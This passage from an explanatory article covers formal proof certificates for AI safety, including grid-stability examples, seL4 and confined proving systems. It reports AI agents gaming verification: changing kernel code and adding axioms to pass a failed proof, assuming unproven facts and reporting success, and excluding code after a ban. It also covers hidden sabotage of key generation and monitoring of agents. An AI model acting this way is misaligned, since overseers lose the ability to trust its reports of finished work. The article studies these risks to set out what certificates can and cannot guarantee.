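Processors are easier to model than most of the world, because manufacturers build them to follow a published specification. Ammann discusses certificates for systems such as power grids, where an AI system searches for a mathematical function that proves the grid is stable. For example, suppose x is how far the grid's frequency is from its target, and in the model a controller halves x every second. Then x² falls to a quarter of its value every second, so x shrinks towards zero. The function x² is the certificate,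 and anyone can check it quickly.

In this model, the controller corrects the frequency by half of x. If the real equipment responds five times as strongly, the correction is 2.5 times x. A deviation of 1 then becomes −1.5, then 2.25, then about −3.4, and the grid becomes unstable. The certificate is still correct about the model, so someone has to measure the equipment to find the problem.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that a world model should, where possible, be cautious and allow for more than will really happen. The seL4 proof allows for anything that programs running on the kernel are able to do, so nobody needs to predict how they will behave. This works because a kernel can protect itself from any program. A delivery robot can't protect pedestrians from everything they might do, including throwing themselves under its wheels. If its model allows for that, no useful plan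 is provably safe, but if the model rules it out, the guarantee depends on how people really behave.

The bridges fit this pattern too, because engineers could compare their theory with thousands of bridges and correct it when one fell. Nobody could safely do the same with a model of how a very powerful AI system affects a whole society. Proofs that are easy to produce are therefore likely to spread certification through software and hardware first, and then to machines that people can measure well. Beyond that, the quality of the models will limit what can be certified, however many proofs are produced.

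Ammann's plan is also politically more modest than the original programme, which was meant to build agreement that powerful AI systems should operate only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks their guarantees. She now considers timely international agreement less likely, and the programme concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

### What a certificate leaves out about the AI system

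Lean accepts a valid proof no matter who wrote it, so an honest agent and a deceptive one could submit the same file. People therefore can't infer anything from the proof about the conduct or aims of the system that produced it.

Agents in both software projects did things that a valid proof would not have revealed. One agent, assigned to prove that xv6 allocates files correctly, missed a bug in the code. When the proof failed, the agent changed the kernel's code and added an axiom to get past the problem. In Philipp's project, an agent that could not prove certain facts told the prover to assume them, then reported success. After Philipp prohibited this, agents began excluding code from the proofs.

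An agent can also fail to point out an important problem. Near the end of the xv6 project, Kaashoek and Zeldovich asked an agent to confirm that all the work was finished. It replied that the theorem about surviving power failures was empty, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. Rocq had accepted the theorem, which was true but useless with that assumption. An agent had recorded the problem in a long design document that the researchers hadn't read in full.

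Certificates protect people from an untrustworthy system only where those people rely on nothing beyond the certified facts. A program that provably never crashes can still send its user's passwords to a stranger. In Philipp's collection, the proofs don't cover the code that fetches random numbers for secret keys. If a hostile agent made those numbers predictable, all 49,280 proofs would still pass and messages would still arrive normally.

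The safest arrangement is still a system with no connection to the outside world that proves only theorems people have chosen, while a checker reports a single yes or no. If the operators also destroy each proof without reading it, a hostile system could influence people only by withholding proofs. This could still mislead them. For example, if the system withheld a proof that a firewall was secure, they might take the failure as evidence that the firewall was insecure.

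Anthropic's agents did not work this way when they proved Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of them spent eleven days running programs, choosing tasks and exchanging notes, with little human direction. Lean checked the proof they produced but nothing else they did. To keep such agents safe, people have to restrict what they can reach and monitor what they do, just as they would for agents writing ordinary software. Anthropic also published all 13 million lines so that other people could study and reuse them, which a strictly confined system would not allow.

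A certificate also does not show that the theorem was worth proving. A company could have its agents prove thousands of facts about how its firewall handles data and never have them check whether an attacker can guess the administrator's password. If the agents also suggest what to prove, they can direct attention away from a weakness without submitting a false proof.
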